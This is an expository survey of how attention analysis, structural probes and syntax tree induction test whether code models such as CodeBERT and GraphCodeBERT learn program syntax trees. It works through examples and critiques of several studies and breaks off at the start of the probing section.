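# Attention analysis, structural probing and syntax tree induction for code language models: what each method shows

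## Code models, syntax trees and the three methods

A code model is a neural network trained wholly or largely on source code. Programmers use code models to search for code, complete it, repair it and translate it between programming languages. During training, the network receives program text as a long string of small pieces and learns to predict pieces that have been hidden or altered. A program also has a tree structure, because the grammar of its programming language groups the pieces into expressions, the expressions into statements and the statements into blocks.

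Attention analysis, structural probing and syntax tree induction are three methods for testing how much of a program's syntax tree a code model has learned. In attention analysis, researchers compare the tree with the weights the model uses to relate one piece of the program to another. In structural probing, they train a small map on the model's internal vectors and check whether distances between the mapped vectors match distances in the tree. In syntax tree induction, they build a tree from the model's internal values, with no extra training, and compare it with the correct one. All three methods come from research on natural languages, mostly English. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, first applied them together to code models. It reported positive results from all three, though for tree induction only "to a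 certain extent".

Every compiler contains a parser, a program that works out the syntax tree from the rules of the grammar, quickly and without error, so nobody needs a language model to produce one. Wan and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict tokens had come to represent the grammar. The models did well at tasks such as code search, and no one could say why. A grasp of grammar might explain their performance, but finding that a model represents grammar would not prove this, because a model can hold information that plays no part in its output. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) makes this point about natural language. The 337 papers it reviews together show that language models encode a good deal of syntax, but only 19 per cent of the work intervenes on a model to see what the syntax does.

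Correct syntax trees are much easier to get for code than for English. Linguists have to annotate English sentences by hand or rely on a parser that makes mistakes, and they disagree about which tree is right. With a fixed grammar, a parser immediately produces the correct tree for any valid program, so researchers can test as many programs as they want.

### Tokens, layers and attention

The models in this report are Transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A Transformer works on tokens, which are often smaller than the keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks that a programmer would call tokens. Its tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent strings whole and splits rarer ones into subwords, so a name like `exit_code` might reach the model as `exit`, `_` and `code`.

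The syntax tree has one leaf for the whole name and none for its subwords, so Wan and colleagues average the representations of a token's subwords. Their results all concern whole code tokens, which is what "token" means below.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since nothing else in the network would preserve the order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. This new vector is called the token's hidden vector, and it has 768 numbers in both models that Wan and colleagues studied. Two occurrences of a variable `a` enter the first layer with vectors that differ only because of their positions, and leave it with vectors that also depend on the surrounding code. Any information about grammar beyond single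 tokens and their positions must therefore come from the layers.

It enters through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For every token *i* a head computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, each by multiplying the token's hidden vector by a matrix that the model learned in training. The attention weight that token *i* gives token *j* is then

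αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √dₖ)

where dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all tokens *m*. This is the softmax function. It turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate. If the components of q and k are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, and without the division long vectors would push nearly all the weight onto a single token. (Wan and colleagues print the formula with the length of the full hidden vector in place of dₖ. This looks like a slip of notation and should do no harm, since they take the weights from the running model.)

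The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight αᵢⱼ. So a head with a large αᵢⱼ moves information from token *j* to token *i*, and a table of attention weights records where the information came from. For a program of seven tokens, each head has a table of 49 weights. If a head spread its attention evenly, every weight would be 1/7, or about 0.14. The layer joins the outputs of its heads and passes the result through a small network that processes each token separately, which produces the new hidden vectors.

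Which cells can be filled depends on the kind of model. In an encoder model, every token can attend to the whole input. In a left-to-right model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. This leaves 28 of the 49 cells. The difference matters for any test of grammar, because an encoder's hidden vector for an opening `if` can reflect the condition and the block that follow. In a left-to-right model, that vector is the same whatever comes next, so information about how the statement continues can appear only at later tokens. Most current code generators are left-to-right models, while the models in the 2022 study are encoders.

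### CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and their training data

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) presented *CodeBERT* as a model for both programming languages and English. It has the same architecture as RoBERTa-base, an earlier encoder model for English text, with 125 million parameters in 12 layers of 12 heads each. The version that did best at code search started from RoBERTa's trained weights. They trained the model on two tasks. In masked language modelling, they hid 15 per cent of the tokens in a function and its description, and the model predicted them from the rest. In replaced token detection, a simple statistical generator swapped some tokens for plausible alternatives, so that `==` might become `>`, and the model judged whether each token was the original.

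Neither task involves a syntax tree. Feng and colleagues treat code as a plain sequence of tokens and do not mark which programming language a function is in. Knowing the grammar could still help with these tasks. For example, a hidden `:` in a line of Python is easier to guess for someone who can tell that the condition of an `if` has just ended.

The training data came from the CodeSearchNet corpus, which Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*. They collected functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby from public GitHub repositories that at least one other project used and whose licences allowed redistribution. The corpus has 6,452,446 functions, of which 2,326,976 come with documentation. For the documented part they also removed near-duplicates, functions shorter than three lines and functions with "test" in their names. (Feng and colleagues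 report about 6.4 million functions *without* documentation as training data, but their figure is identical to Husain and colleagues' total for the whole corpus. Presumably it includes the documented functions with the descriptions taken off.)

In *GraphCodeBERT*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) added data flow to CodeBERT. They kept its 12 layers, 12 heads and 768 numbers per token, started from its weights and trained for another 200,000 batches on documented functions from the same corpus. A program's data flow is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show where each variable's value comes from. In `v = max_value - min_value`, arrows run from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`. The model receives the variables as extra input after the code, and a mask lets one variable attend to another only along the arrows. Alongside masked language modelling, Guo and colleagues trained the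 model on two new tasks. It had to predict the arrows hidden at a random 20 per cent of the variables, and to predict which token in the code each variable in the graph came from.

GraphCodeBERT never receives the syntax tree, although Wan and colleagues describe it as taking in the syntax structure of code. Guo and colleagues run a parser only to find the variables from which they build the data flow graph. They decided against including the tree because it brings an "unnecessarily deep hierarchy"; when they tried feeding trees to a model for code search in Ruby, its results on inputs shorter than 128 tokens got worse. So if GraphCodeBERT does better than CodeBERT on some test of grammar, the improvement did not come from seeing trees. Data flow may have helped indirectly, and so may the additional training, whatever its content. Comparing the two finished models cannot separate these effects.

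Wan and colleagues ran their analyses on the Python, Java and PHP parts of CodeSearchNet, the same corpus from which both models had learned.

### The syntax tree of a small program

Take a one-line piece of Python:

`if a == b: return a`

It has seven tokens: `if`, `a`, `==`, `b`, `:`, `return` and `a`. A parser assigns it this tree:

```
if_statement
├── if
├── comparison
│   ├── a
│   ├── ==
│   └── b
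├── :
└── block
    └── return_statement
        ├── return
        └── a
```

The tokens are the leaves. The other nodes (`if_statement`, `comparison`, `block`, `return_statement`) are the grammar's names for groups of tokens and do not appear in the program text. Researchers call this tree an abstract syntax tree, or AST, although compiler writers often use that name for a smaller tree without keywords and punctuation. The trees discussed here include every token.

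Two tokens are siblings if they have the same parent. `if` and `:` are siblings, though three tokens stand between them. Any two of `a`, `==` and `b` inside the comparison are also siblings, as are `return` and the final `a`. Of the 21 pairs that seven tokens can form, 5 are siblings. Wan and colleagues call a parent and its children a "motif structure", and regard a program's syntax as a collection of such motifs.

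The tree distance between two tokens is the number of edges on the path from one to the other. The path from `if` to `:` goes up to `if_statement` and back down, so the distance is 2. The path from `if` to the first `a` goes up to `if_statement`, then down through `comparison`, so the distance is 3. The path from the first `a` to `return` goes up through `comparison` to `if_statement`, then down through `block` and `return_statement`, so the distance is 5. The smallest possible distance between two tokens is 2, the distance between siblings, because a leaf's only neighbour is its parent.

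The two occurrences of `a` are also 5 edges apart, in different branches of the syntax tree. A programmer would call them closely related because they name the same variable, but that relation is part of data flow, not grammar.

### Split heights

Tree induction needs a different measure. The procedure splits a sequence of tokens in two, then keeps splitting each part in two until only single tokens are left. The resulting tree is binary, meaning that every node above the leaves has exactly two children. Syntax trees are not binary, since the `if_statement` above has four children and the `block` has one. The syntax tree therefore has to be converted to a binary tree before the same notation can describe both.

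Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018) set out rules for this in *Straight to the Tree*, a paper on parsing English and Chinese, and Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, written with Martin Weyssow and Houari Sahraoui, carry them over to code. A node whose only child is another inner node merges with that child. In the example, `block` and `return_statement` become one node. If a chain of such nodes ends in a single token, as with a lone `break`, the chain disappears and the token takes over its label. A node with more than two children splits off its first child, and a new, nameless node holds the others; if that node still has more than two children, it splits in the same way. The `if_statement` thus becomes `if` on one side and everything else on the other, and "everything else" becomes the comparison on one side and `: return a` on the other. The comparison splits into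 `a` and `== b`. In brackets, the binary tree is

(`if` ((`a` (`==` `b`)) (`:` (`return` `a`))))

A leaf has height 0, and any other node is one higher than the taller of its two children. The pairs (`==` `b`) and (`return` `a`) have height 1. The comparison has height 2, and so does the node that joins `:` to `return a`. The node above these two has height 3, and the root, which adds the `if`, has height 4.

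The split height of two neighbouring tokens is the height of the lowest node that joins them. There are six gaps between seven tokens, and from left to right their split heights are (4, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1). Shen and colleagues, like most of the literature, use the term "syntactic distance", which invites confusion with tree distance. The two measures differ even on neighbouring tokens:

| Gap | `if` – `a` | `a` – `==` | `==` – `b` | `b` – `:` | `:` – `return` | `return` – `a` |
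|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Split height | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The greatest tree distance is between `:` and `return`, because `return` is deep in its branch. The binary tree divides first between `if` and `a`, so the split height is greatest there. Tree distance is defined for all 21 pairs of tokens, but the induction procedure uses split height only for the 6 pairs of neighbouring tokens.

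Six numbers are enough to rebuild the binary tree. The first cut is at the largest number, 4, and separates `if` from the rest. The next is at the 3 in the remaining (2, 1, 3, 2, 1), and separates `a == b` from `: return a`. Cutting each of these parts at its 2 and then at its 1 completes the tree. The exact values don't matter. Shen and colleagues accept any six numbers in the same order of size, but rebuilding the tree requires even less. For example, (6, 3, 1, 5, 4, 2) gives the same tree, because the left and right halves can be cut in either order. This makes the idea useful for studying a language model, because any number that a researcher can compute for each gap, on any scale, yields a tree.

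A tree rebuilt from split heights has the right groups but no labels, so nothing in it marks one group as a comparison and another as a block. To recover the whole syntax tree, Hernández López and his co-authors need two further lists, one of labels for the gaps and one of labels for the tokens. The heights also depend partly on a convention, because `if_statement` joins its four children all at once in the original tree, and Python's grammar doesn't specify which to split off first. Shen and colleagues note that a node with many children can be divided in any way, and they choose to split off the first child. If they had split off the last child instead, the same line of Python would have split heights of (3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 1).

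### What goes into each method and what comes out

Attention analysis takes the attention weights that one head computes for a collection of programs, together with the programs' syntax trees. Wan and colleagues count how many of the large weights link sibling tokens. The output is a proportion for each head, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads can have up to 144 proportions. The method requires no training. It uses the tree only to check whether tokens are siblings, so it treats a weight between `if` and the first `a`, at distance 3, the same as one between the first `a` and `return`, at distance 5.

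A structural probe predicts all the tree distances between tokens from the hidden vectors of one layer. Researchers train a matrix on programs whose trees they know, so that multiplying the vectors by it brings the squared distance between any two close to the number of edges between their tokens in the tree. They then apply the matrix to other programs. For the running example, this would give 21 predicted distances. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true distances. It compares only their rank order and runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order, so a probe that doubled every distance would still score 1.

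John Hewitt and Christopher Manning devised the structural probe in 2019 for dependency trees, which connect the words of a sentence directly to one another. Every node in such a tree is a word with its own hidden vector. The inner nodes of a code syntax tree have no vectors because they are not in the input, so a probe can infer them only from the distances between leaves.

Tree induction can use either hidden vectors or attention weights. Wan and colleagues measure how much each pair of neighbouring tokens differs in its hidden vectors or in its rows of attention weights. They assume that tokens with similar values belong together in the tree, so they use the differences as split heights and cut at the largest, as above. The output is a binary tree without labels, and they use the code's syntax tree only to score it.

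The scoring uses precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of groups in the induced tree that are also in the parser's tree. Recall is the share of groups in the parser's tree that are also in the induced tree. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either is low. If an induced tree had 5 groups, the parser's tree had 4, and 3 groups were in both, precision would be 0.60, recall 0.75 and F1 about 0.67.

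## Measuring whether attention links related tokens

If a code model has learned the grammar of Python, some of its attention heads may move information mainly between tokens that the grammar groups together. Wan and colleagues look for such heads with an alignment score, using a formula that Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied to models of proteins. The score treats each large attention weight as a guess that two tokens are siblings, and gives the share of guesses that are right:

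p = Σ [αᵢⱼ > 0.3] · f(i, j) / Σ [αᵢⱼ > 0.3]

Both sums run over all ordered pairs of tokens in all the programs. The square bracket is 1 when the weight exceeds 0.3, and f(i, j) is 1 when tokens *i* and *j* are siblings; otherwise, each is 0. So p is the precision of the head's large weights.

Wan and colleagues ignore attention to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and separate its parts, because earlier work on English had found that heads attend to the separator when no other token is relevant to them. They note in a footnote that they also exclude siblings that are adjacent in the text. They drop any head with fewer than 100 weights above 0.3, a threshold chosen to keep only confident weights while leaving enough to count. They did not test other values.

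The attention weights from each token add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. Suppose that in `if a == b: return a` a head has only four weights above 0.3: 0.6 from `:` to `if`, 0.5 from `b` to the first `a`, 0.7 from the final `a` to the first `a`, and 0.4 from `return` to `if`. Only the first two join siblings that are not neighbours, so the head scores 50 per cent. The link between the two occurrences of `a` counts as a miss because it belongs to data flow.

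### What a head without grammar would score

A score of 50 per cent sounds middling, but it has to be compared with what a head would get by chance. The seven tokens of the example form 21 pairs, of which 6 are neighbours. Among the other 15, only `if` with `:` and `a` with `b` are siblings. A head that picked non-neighbouring pairs at random would therefore be right 2 times in 15, or 13 per cent. (The footnote allows another reading, on which neighbouring pairs stay in the lower sum and count as misses. The chance rate is then 2 in 21, or about 10 per cent.)

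A random head is right less often in longer programs, because each token gains many more non-siblings than siblings. If every token in a 100-token function had three siblings that were not its neighbours, a random head would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

Real heads do not choose tokens at random, and many attend to a fixed position, such as the token two places back. A head that always attends two places back links siblings in 1 case out of 5 in the running example. In the call `f(a, b, c)`, it does so in 5 cases out of 6, or 83 per cent, because the brackets, arguments and commas all have the same parent. Such a head can therefore score well on code with many argument lists without using any grammatical information.

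Wan and colleagues report neither kind of baseline. Their best scores are too high to come from picking pairs at random. If 144 random heads each had 100 independent large weights and a chance rate of 13 per cent, the highest-scoring head would reach about 22 per cent. A fixed-position head is harder to rule out as the explanation, and they use a second measure to address it.

### Separating position from content

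The second measure is variability. It compares a head's weight from position *i* to position *j* in one program, αᵢⱼ(c), with the average of that weight over all programs, ᾱᵢⱼ:

variability = Σ |αᵢⱼ(c) − ᾱᵢⱼ| / (2 · Σ αᵢⱼ(c))

A head that always attends to the next token has the same weights in every program and scores 0. Now take a head that puts all its attention on a single token, but on a different one depending on the code. If the choice falls equally often on two positions, the variability is 0.5. If it falls equally often on ten, the variability is 0.9. (The inner sum, as Wan and colleagues print it, stops at the token itself. It comes from a study of a left-to-right model, and in an encoder it would miss the attention to later tokens.)

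The measure uses only the first ten tokens of each program, so that there is enough data for every position. Python functions tend to open in the same way, with `def`, a name, a bracket and often `self`, so a head that always attended to the opening bracket would appear to follow position. The measure is therefore more likely to mistake a content head for a position head than the reverse, which makes a high value fairly good evidence that a head depends on content.

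The experiment used 5,000 snippets drawn at random from the training part of CodeSearchNet, with long ones cut off at 512 tokens. The highest alignment was 67.25 per cent in CodeBERT, for head 1 in layer 11, and 59 per cent in GraphCodeBERT, for head 9 in layer 12. CodeBERT's best head also had high variability, so it doesn't simply attend to a fixed position. By contrast, head 3 in layer 2 mostly attends to the next token, and head 11 in layer 5 spreads its attention almost evenly, with a variability of 0.25.

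The variability result rules out fixed position as the explanation for the 67.25 per cent, but some trivial explanations remain. An opening bracket and its closing partner are siblings wherever they occur, so a head that only matched brackets would score close to 100 per cent while capturing a small part of the grammar. Wan and colleagues conclude that attention "aligns strongly" with syntax, but they do not break the score down by type of token, and a score for one head out of 144 cannot show how much of the grammar that head covers.

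### How many relations the heads miss

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) studied coverage in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They used 3,000 Python programs from the CodeSearchNet test split, without comments or documentation. They examined CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and several models that pair an encoder with a left-to-right decoder, including CodeT5 and PLBART.

Anand and colleagues first object that a cut-off of 0.3 discards more than 99.5 per cent of the attention weights. In CodeBERT, only 0.14 per cent of the weights exceed it. This objection is weaker than it seems, because each token can have at most three weights above 0.3. In a program of 200 tokens, that is at most 1.5 per cent of the weights, whatever the model has learned. The cut-off they prefer, 0.05, still discards about 98.4 per cent of CodeBERT's weights.

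The second complaint is stronger. At a cut-off of 0.3, precision is high but recall is very low. Large weights usually join siblings, but nearly all pairs of siblings have no large weight between them. A head that links `for` to `in` wherever they occur, and has no other large weights, has perfect precision but captures almost none of the tree. Anand and colleagues therefore rank heads by F-score (F1), which combines precision and recall. They tried a range of cut-offs on every head in several layers and models, and for most heads the F-score was highest at 0.05.

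With that cut-off, they picked the head with the best F-score in each layer and measured its recall. Recall was 30 to 40 per cent for syntactic relations and around 50 per cent for data-flow relations. They conclude that the models do not encode most relations between code tokens in their attention.

The recall figures do not fully support the conclusion, because each describes a single head and a CodeBERT layer has twelve. If one head links the parts of a comparison and another links function arguments, each has low recall, but the layer covers both. A recall of 30 to 40 per cent is also far above chance for one head. A head that linked a random 1.6 per cent of possible pairs, which is CodeBERT's average share of weights above 0.05, would link about 1.6 per cent of the siblings. The figures do show that no single head holds anything close to the complete syntax tree, though a reader of the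 2022 paper might easily have thought one did.

### Next-token attention

Anand and colleagues also argue that a head can get high precision just by attending to the next token, because a code token is always related to the next one unless a line break separates them. In their example, layer 9 of CodeBERT, the head with the highest precision mostly attends to the next token.

The premise is too strong, because only 3 of the 6 neighbouring pairs in the running example are siblings, even though all seven tokens are on one line. The other three pairs are `if` and `a`, `b` and `:`, and `:` and `return`. Still, 50 per cent is much higher than 13 per cent, so counting neighbours would inflate the precision of a next-token head.

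Wan and colleagues, however, say they did not count neighbouring tokens. If their footnote means that they removed neighbours from both the numerator and the denominator, a head that attends only to the next token has no large weights left and drops out of the analysis. If they removed neighbours only from the numerator, such a head scores zero. In both cases, next-token attention cannot have produced the 67.25 per cent if their program did what the footnote describes. The objection does apply to the precision that Anand and colleagues compute, which includes neighbours.

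The same applies to their F-score. In the running example, a next-token head makes 6 links, 3 of which join siblings. The tree contains 5 sibling pairs, or 10 links when each direction counts separately, so the head has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 30 per cent without using any grammar. Its recall would be lower on longer programs with larger groups of siblings. But some of the reported 30 to 40 per cent must come from neighbouring tokens, and nobody has said how much.

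Attention from a token to itself raises a similar doubt. The formula for the alignment score covers all pairs, including *i* = *j*, and every token has the same parent as itself, so the formula as written counts this attention towards the score. Wan and colleagues do not mention how they treated these weights.

### Keywords and identifiers

To find out which relations the heads miss, Anand and colleagues turn each head into a graph, with an edge for every attention weight above 0.05. They compare it with the data-flow graph, a graph of all sibling pairs, and a non-identifier graph, which contains only sibling pairs of "syntactic" tokens such as keywords, operators and brackets. For each comparison, they count the edges they must add or delete to turn the head's graph into the program's (the graph edit distance) and divide by the number of tokens.

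In the running example, the full graph has five edges, and the non-identifier graph has one, between `if` and `:`. Suppose a head links `if` with `:` and `return` with the final `a`. Deleting the second link gives the non-identifier graph, so the distance to it is 1/7 per token. Adding the three links inside the comparison gives the full graph, so the distance to it is 3/7.

For all the models, the distance to the full graph was about 1.5 to 2 times the distance to the non-identifier graph. Anand and colleagues infer that attention does not encode the relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers. They add that a model whose attention lacks these relations cannot determine which path a program will take, because the keyword `if` receives no information from its condition.

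The arithmetic supports something weaker. When extra edges enter the comparison, each one that the head lacks raises the distance by one, and each one that it has lowers the distance by one. The total therefore rises whenever the head lacks more than half of the extra edges. In the example it rises from 1 to 3 even though the head has the link between `return` and `a`, a keyword and an identifier. The extra edges also include siblings that are both identifiers, such as `a` and `b` in the comparison, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with keywords. (All this assumes that the calculation matches each token with itself. If it allows tokens to trade places at no cost, it compares only the shapes of the two graphs, and the paper's description does not quite exclude this.)

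The study's example also has a problem. In the best head of CodeBERT's layer 9, the keyword `if` attends to `is` but not to the identifier `ignore`. If the line has a form like `if ignore is None:`, neither token is a sibling of `if`, because both belong to the comparison one level down. By the study's own standard, `if` should then attend to neither token, so the head's error is its attention to `is`.

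Information can also pass between two tokens when a head doesn't link them directly. For example, `==` can collect information from `a` and `b` in one layer, and `if` can collect it from `==` in a later one. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) describes this kind of relay in its theory of how Transformers learn dependencies, in which a deeper layer can follow the next link once a head has copied the contents of an intermediate token. Comparing single heads with the syntax tree cannot detect this relay.

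A later paper on chatbots that write queries for analysing programs, *Less Is More* (2026), nevertheless cites the finding without qualification as a reason to expect fragile queries "regardless of model scale". The attention results show only that few heads link keywords directly to names. Finding out whether a model can connect the two at all requires examining its hidden vectors and its output.

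### CAT-score

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CAT-probing*, avoid the choice of a best head by averaging the twelve heads of a layer. They then compare the layer's average attention with distances in the tree, so that a close relative counts even if it is not a sibling. Their CAT-score is a ratio:

CAT-score = number of pairs with A > θ_A and D < θ_D / number of pairs with A > θ_A or D < θ_D

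Here A is the attention between two tokens and D is their distance. The threshold θ_A is the third quartile of the attention values, so a quarter of the pairs count as strongly linked. The threshold θ_D is the first quartile of the distances, so at most a quarter count as close. Unlike the alignment score, the ratio also penalises close pairs that receive little attention.

If attention were unrelated to distance, a quarter of a quarter of the pairs, or 1/16, would meet both quartile conditions, and 7/16 would meet at least one. The score expected by chance would therefore be 1/7, or about 14 per cent. In practice it would be a little lower, because distances are whole numbers and ties leave fewer than a quarter of the pairs strictly below the quartile.

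Two preparatory steps affect what the score means. Before measuring distances, Chen and colleagues connect neighbouring tokens with extra edges. In the running example, this puts `if` and `==` at a distance of 2 through `a`, which is also the distance between the siblings `if` and `:`. A layer can therefore score well by attending to nearby text. They also keep only the token types that receive the most attention across all the models. For Python, the top three were `for`, `if` and the closing bracket, and for Java they were `public`, string literals and `return`. Because the lists differ, Python and Java scores do not measure quite the same thing.

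Chen and colleagues applied the method to 3,000 programs each in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. GraphCodeBERT scored highest, followed by CodeBERT and then RoBERTa, the English model from which CodeBERT started. The three models ranked in the same order when Chen and colleagues trained them to summarize code, and they take this as confirmation that the score measures something useful. But three models can only come in six orders, so a match is not very surprising, and a fourth model, UniXcoder, did not fit the pattern. They attribute this to its training, which prepared it to work as an encoder, a decoder or both.

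The first two models rank in the opposite order in the 2022 alignment scores, where CodeBERT's best head beat GraphCodeBERT's by eight points. The results are compatible because one study compares the best heads and the other compares averages. Neither result shows conclusively which model's attention follows syntax more closely.

### Aggregated attention graphs

Averaging has a drawback. If one head links `def` firmly to `return` and the other eleven don't, the average is small and the link disappears. Zhang, Li and Jin (2022), in *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, take the maximum instead:

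aggregated attention from *i* to *j* = the largest of the weights αᵢⱼ in the layer's heads

This table is too dense to read because nearly every pair of tokens is linked by some head. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm reduces it to a maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects all the tokens without a loop. A program of seven tokens keeps six links. Each link is labeled with the number of the head it came from. The resulting graph joins tokens directly to each other, with no inner nodes, so it is not a syntax tree and needs a different kind of evaluation.

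In 1,000 Python programs, the graphs from CodeBERT's last layer contained only 9 links between `def` and `return`. After Zhang and colleagues trained the model further to summarise Python functions, there were 122. These links came mainly from heads 10 and 12, while links between occurrences of `self` came mainly from heads 1, 6 and 10. In their example program, `def` and `return` have three nodes between them in the tree, so the alignment score would count a link between them as an error. The link is still sensible, because it joins the start of a function to the place where it returns its result.

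A spanning tree always has the same number of links, whether the weights are meaningful or random, so producing one doesn't show that its links reflect real relationships between tokens. Zhang and colleagues test their graph on the variable misuse task, in which a model has to find where a function uses the wrong variable and point to the right one. They take an existing bug-finding model that receives a hand-designed graph of each program as an extra input, and replace that graph with their own.

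| Graph given to the bug-finding model | Average edges | Bugs found and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 193.3 | 78.18% |
| Neighbouring tokens only | 114.9 | 72.12% |
| Neighbours plus CodeBERT's attention | 185.4 | 77.33% |
| Neighbours plus GraphCodeBERT's attention | 183.2 | 77.81% |

The attention graphs recover 86 per cent of the hand-designed graph's gain over plain word order with CodeBERT and 94 per cent with GraphCodeBERT. This is better evidence than a picture of a graph, and the neighbours-only row addresses the objection that attention merely follows word order. However, the comparison doesn't control for the number of edges. The attention graphs have about 70 more edges than the neighbours-only graph, and extra edges of any kind give a model shortcuts between distant tokens. Adding about 70 random edges to the neighbours-only graph would have shown how much of the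 gain depends on choosing the right ones.

The experiment also provides more evidence about data flow than about syntax. Zhang and colleagues compared their edges with the hand-designed ones and found many that link a variable to its last read or last write, but few that represent control flow, the order in which statements run. Spotting a misused variable depends heavily on the data-flow edges.

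### Weighting attention by what it moves

An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector, so even a token with a weight of 0.6 contributes little information if its vector is tiny. All these measures still count that weight as a strong connection. *Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023) extended this point from research on English to CodeBERT.

Once the heads have computed their outputs, the layer joins them by means of another learned matrix. All the steps after the softmax are linear, so one can rearrange them into a separate contribution from each token in each head:

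output for token *i* = Σ over heads *h* and tokens *j* of αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)

where f(x) is the token's vector after multiplication by the head's value matrix and by the head's part of the joining matrix. What token *j* contributes is the vector αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ), and its length, ‖αf(x)‖, measures the size of the contribution. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much.

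This matters most for the special tokens at the start and end of the input, which in CodeBERT receive a lot of attention but contribute almost nothing. Saad and Sharma found that these tokens receive more attention on average than any kind of code token, but contribute less than identifiers do. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022), an earlier study of Java, reported that identifiers receive more attention than the special tokens, so the two studies' findings on raw weights conflict.

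They then computed the alignment score on 5,000 Python programs, once with attention weights and once with contribution lengths. For the best head in layer 2, it was 54.8 per cent with weights and 83.4 per cent with lengths. In layer 4 it rose from 38.8 to 76.7 per cent, and in layer 12 from 37.4 to 48.1. In layers 3 and 7 the plain weights did slightly better. (They quote layer 10 twice, once with each measure ahead, so one pair of figures presumably belongs to another layer.)

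The improvement is large, but the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Unlike shares, lengths don't add up to 1, so Saad and Sharma rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.3 then selects a different number of pairs in each column, and precision usually changes with the number selected. They report no recall. The score as they describe it also doesn't exclude neighbours, and since heads that follow word order are common in the early layers, some of the 83.4 per cent may come from adjacent siblings. Comparing equal numbers of selected pairs, with neighbours left out, would show how much of the gain remains.

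The choice of measure turns out to decide where in CodeBERT one finds the syntax:

| Study | What counts as a strong link | Agreement with the tree, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Weight above 0.3; best head by precision | Highest in layer 11 |
| Anand and colleagues | Weight above 0.05; best head by F-score | Declines in the deeper layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Top quarter of the layer's average attention | Generally falls with depth |
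| Saad and Sharma | Contribution length above the cut-off; best head | 83.4% in layer 2, 48.1% in layer 12 |

Wan and colleagues attribute their result to heads in deeper layers being better at capturing long distances. Given the other three rows, it seems more likely that a few deep heads have a small number of very accurate links, while earlier layers link more siblings overall. Anand and colleagues found no such decline in the encoder-decoder models, so the decline doesn't occur in all Transformers.

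### Attention studies since 2025

Most interpretability work on code models has centred on attention, according to *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), but recent studies seldom measure how well attention matches the syntax tree. *TokenScope* (2026) takes the tree as given. It parses generated code and displays total attention by statement, line or larger unit to help developers find the parts where the model was uncertain. *CodeTD* (2026) treats attention as a weighted graph, as Zhang and colleagues did, and examines the links between the prompt and the generated code. In its example, correct code has strong links to the prompt and hallucinated code has weak ones. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) measures what individual attention heads contribute to the model's output, specifically its prediction of a closing bracket.

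Zhao and Du study how the links arise in training. They trained a small Transformer on artificial programs made of assignments and additions, and tracked where its attention went. Attention first went to fixed markers such as `=` and `;`. Later it shifted to the variables needed for the calculation, and accuracy jumped at the same time.

The paper's explanation comes from the softmax. The training signal that reaches an attention score is proportional to the attention weight. If a semicolon's score is 5 points above that of the right variable, the variable's weight is below 0.01, so training hardly changes the variable's score until attention to the semicolon weakens. The theory also predicts that once one head has learned a dependency, the others are less likely to learn it, so only a few heads do. If that is right, the low averages are expected and it makes sense to look for the best head.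 However, the paper uses "syntax" to mean frequent local patterns such as separators, not the syntax tree.

The baselines that the 2022 studies lack do exist for models of English. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone. They score each program by intersection over union:

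IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

where A is the head's table of weights and Â the program's prediction. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. When all the values are 0 or 1, this is the same ratio as the CAT-score, but it also works on the weights as they are, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. Hayes and colleagues compare every program with random and uniform attention. On simple English stories, the best programs reached an average of 69 per cent for GPT-2, a left-to-right model, and many of its heads turned out to do little more than attend to the first token. BERT, an encoder like CodeBERT, was harder to match. For a code model, one could enter a program that reads siblings off the parser's tree in the same contest, against programs that attend to the next token, the first token or the matching bracket,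 and see for each head which predicts its weights best.

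## Structural probes: reading the tree from hidden vectors

A structural probe examines the hidden vectors directly, so it can detect information about the tree regardless of how that information reached a token's vector, even if it came through an intermediate token. Attention weights do not show what the vector contains.

### The distance probe

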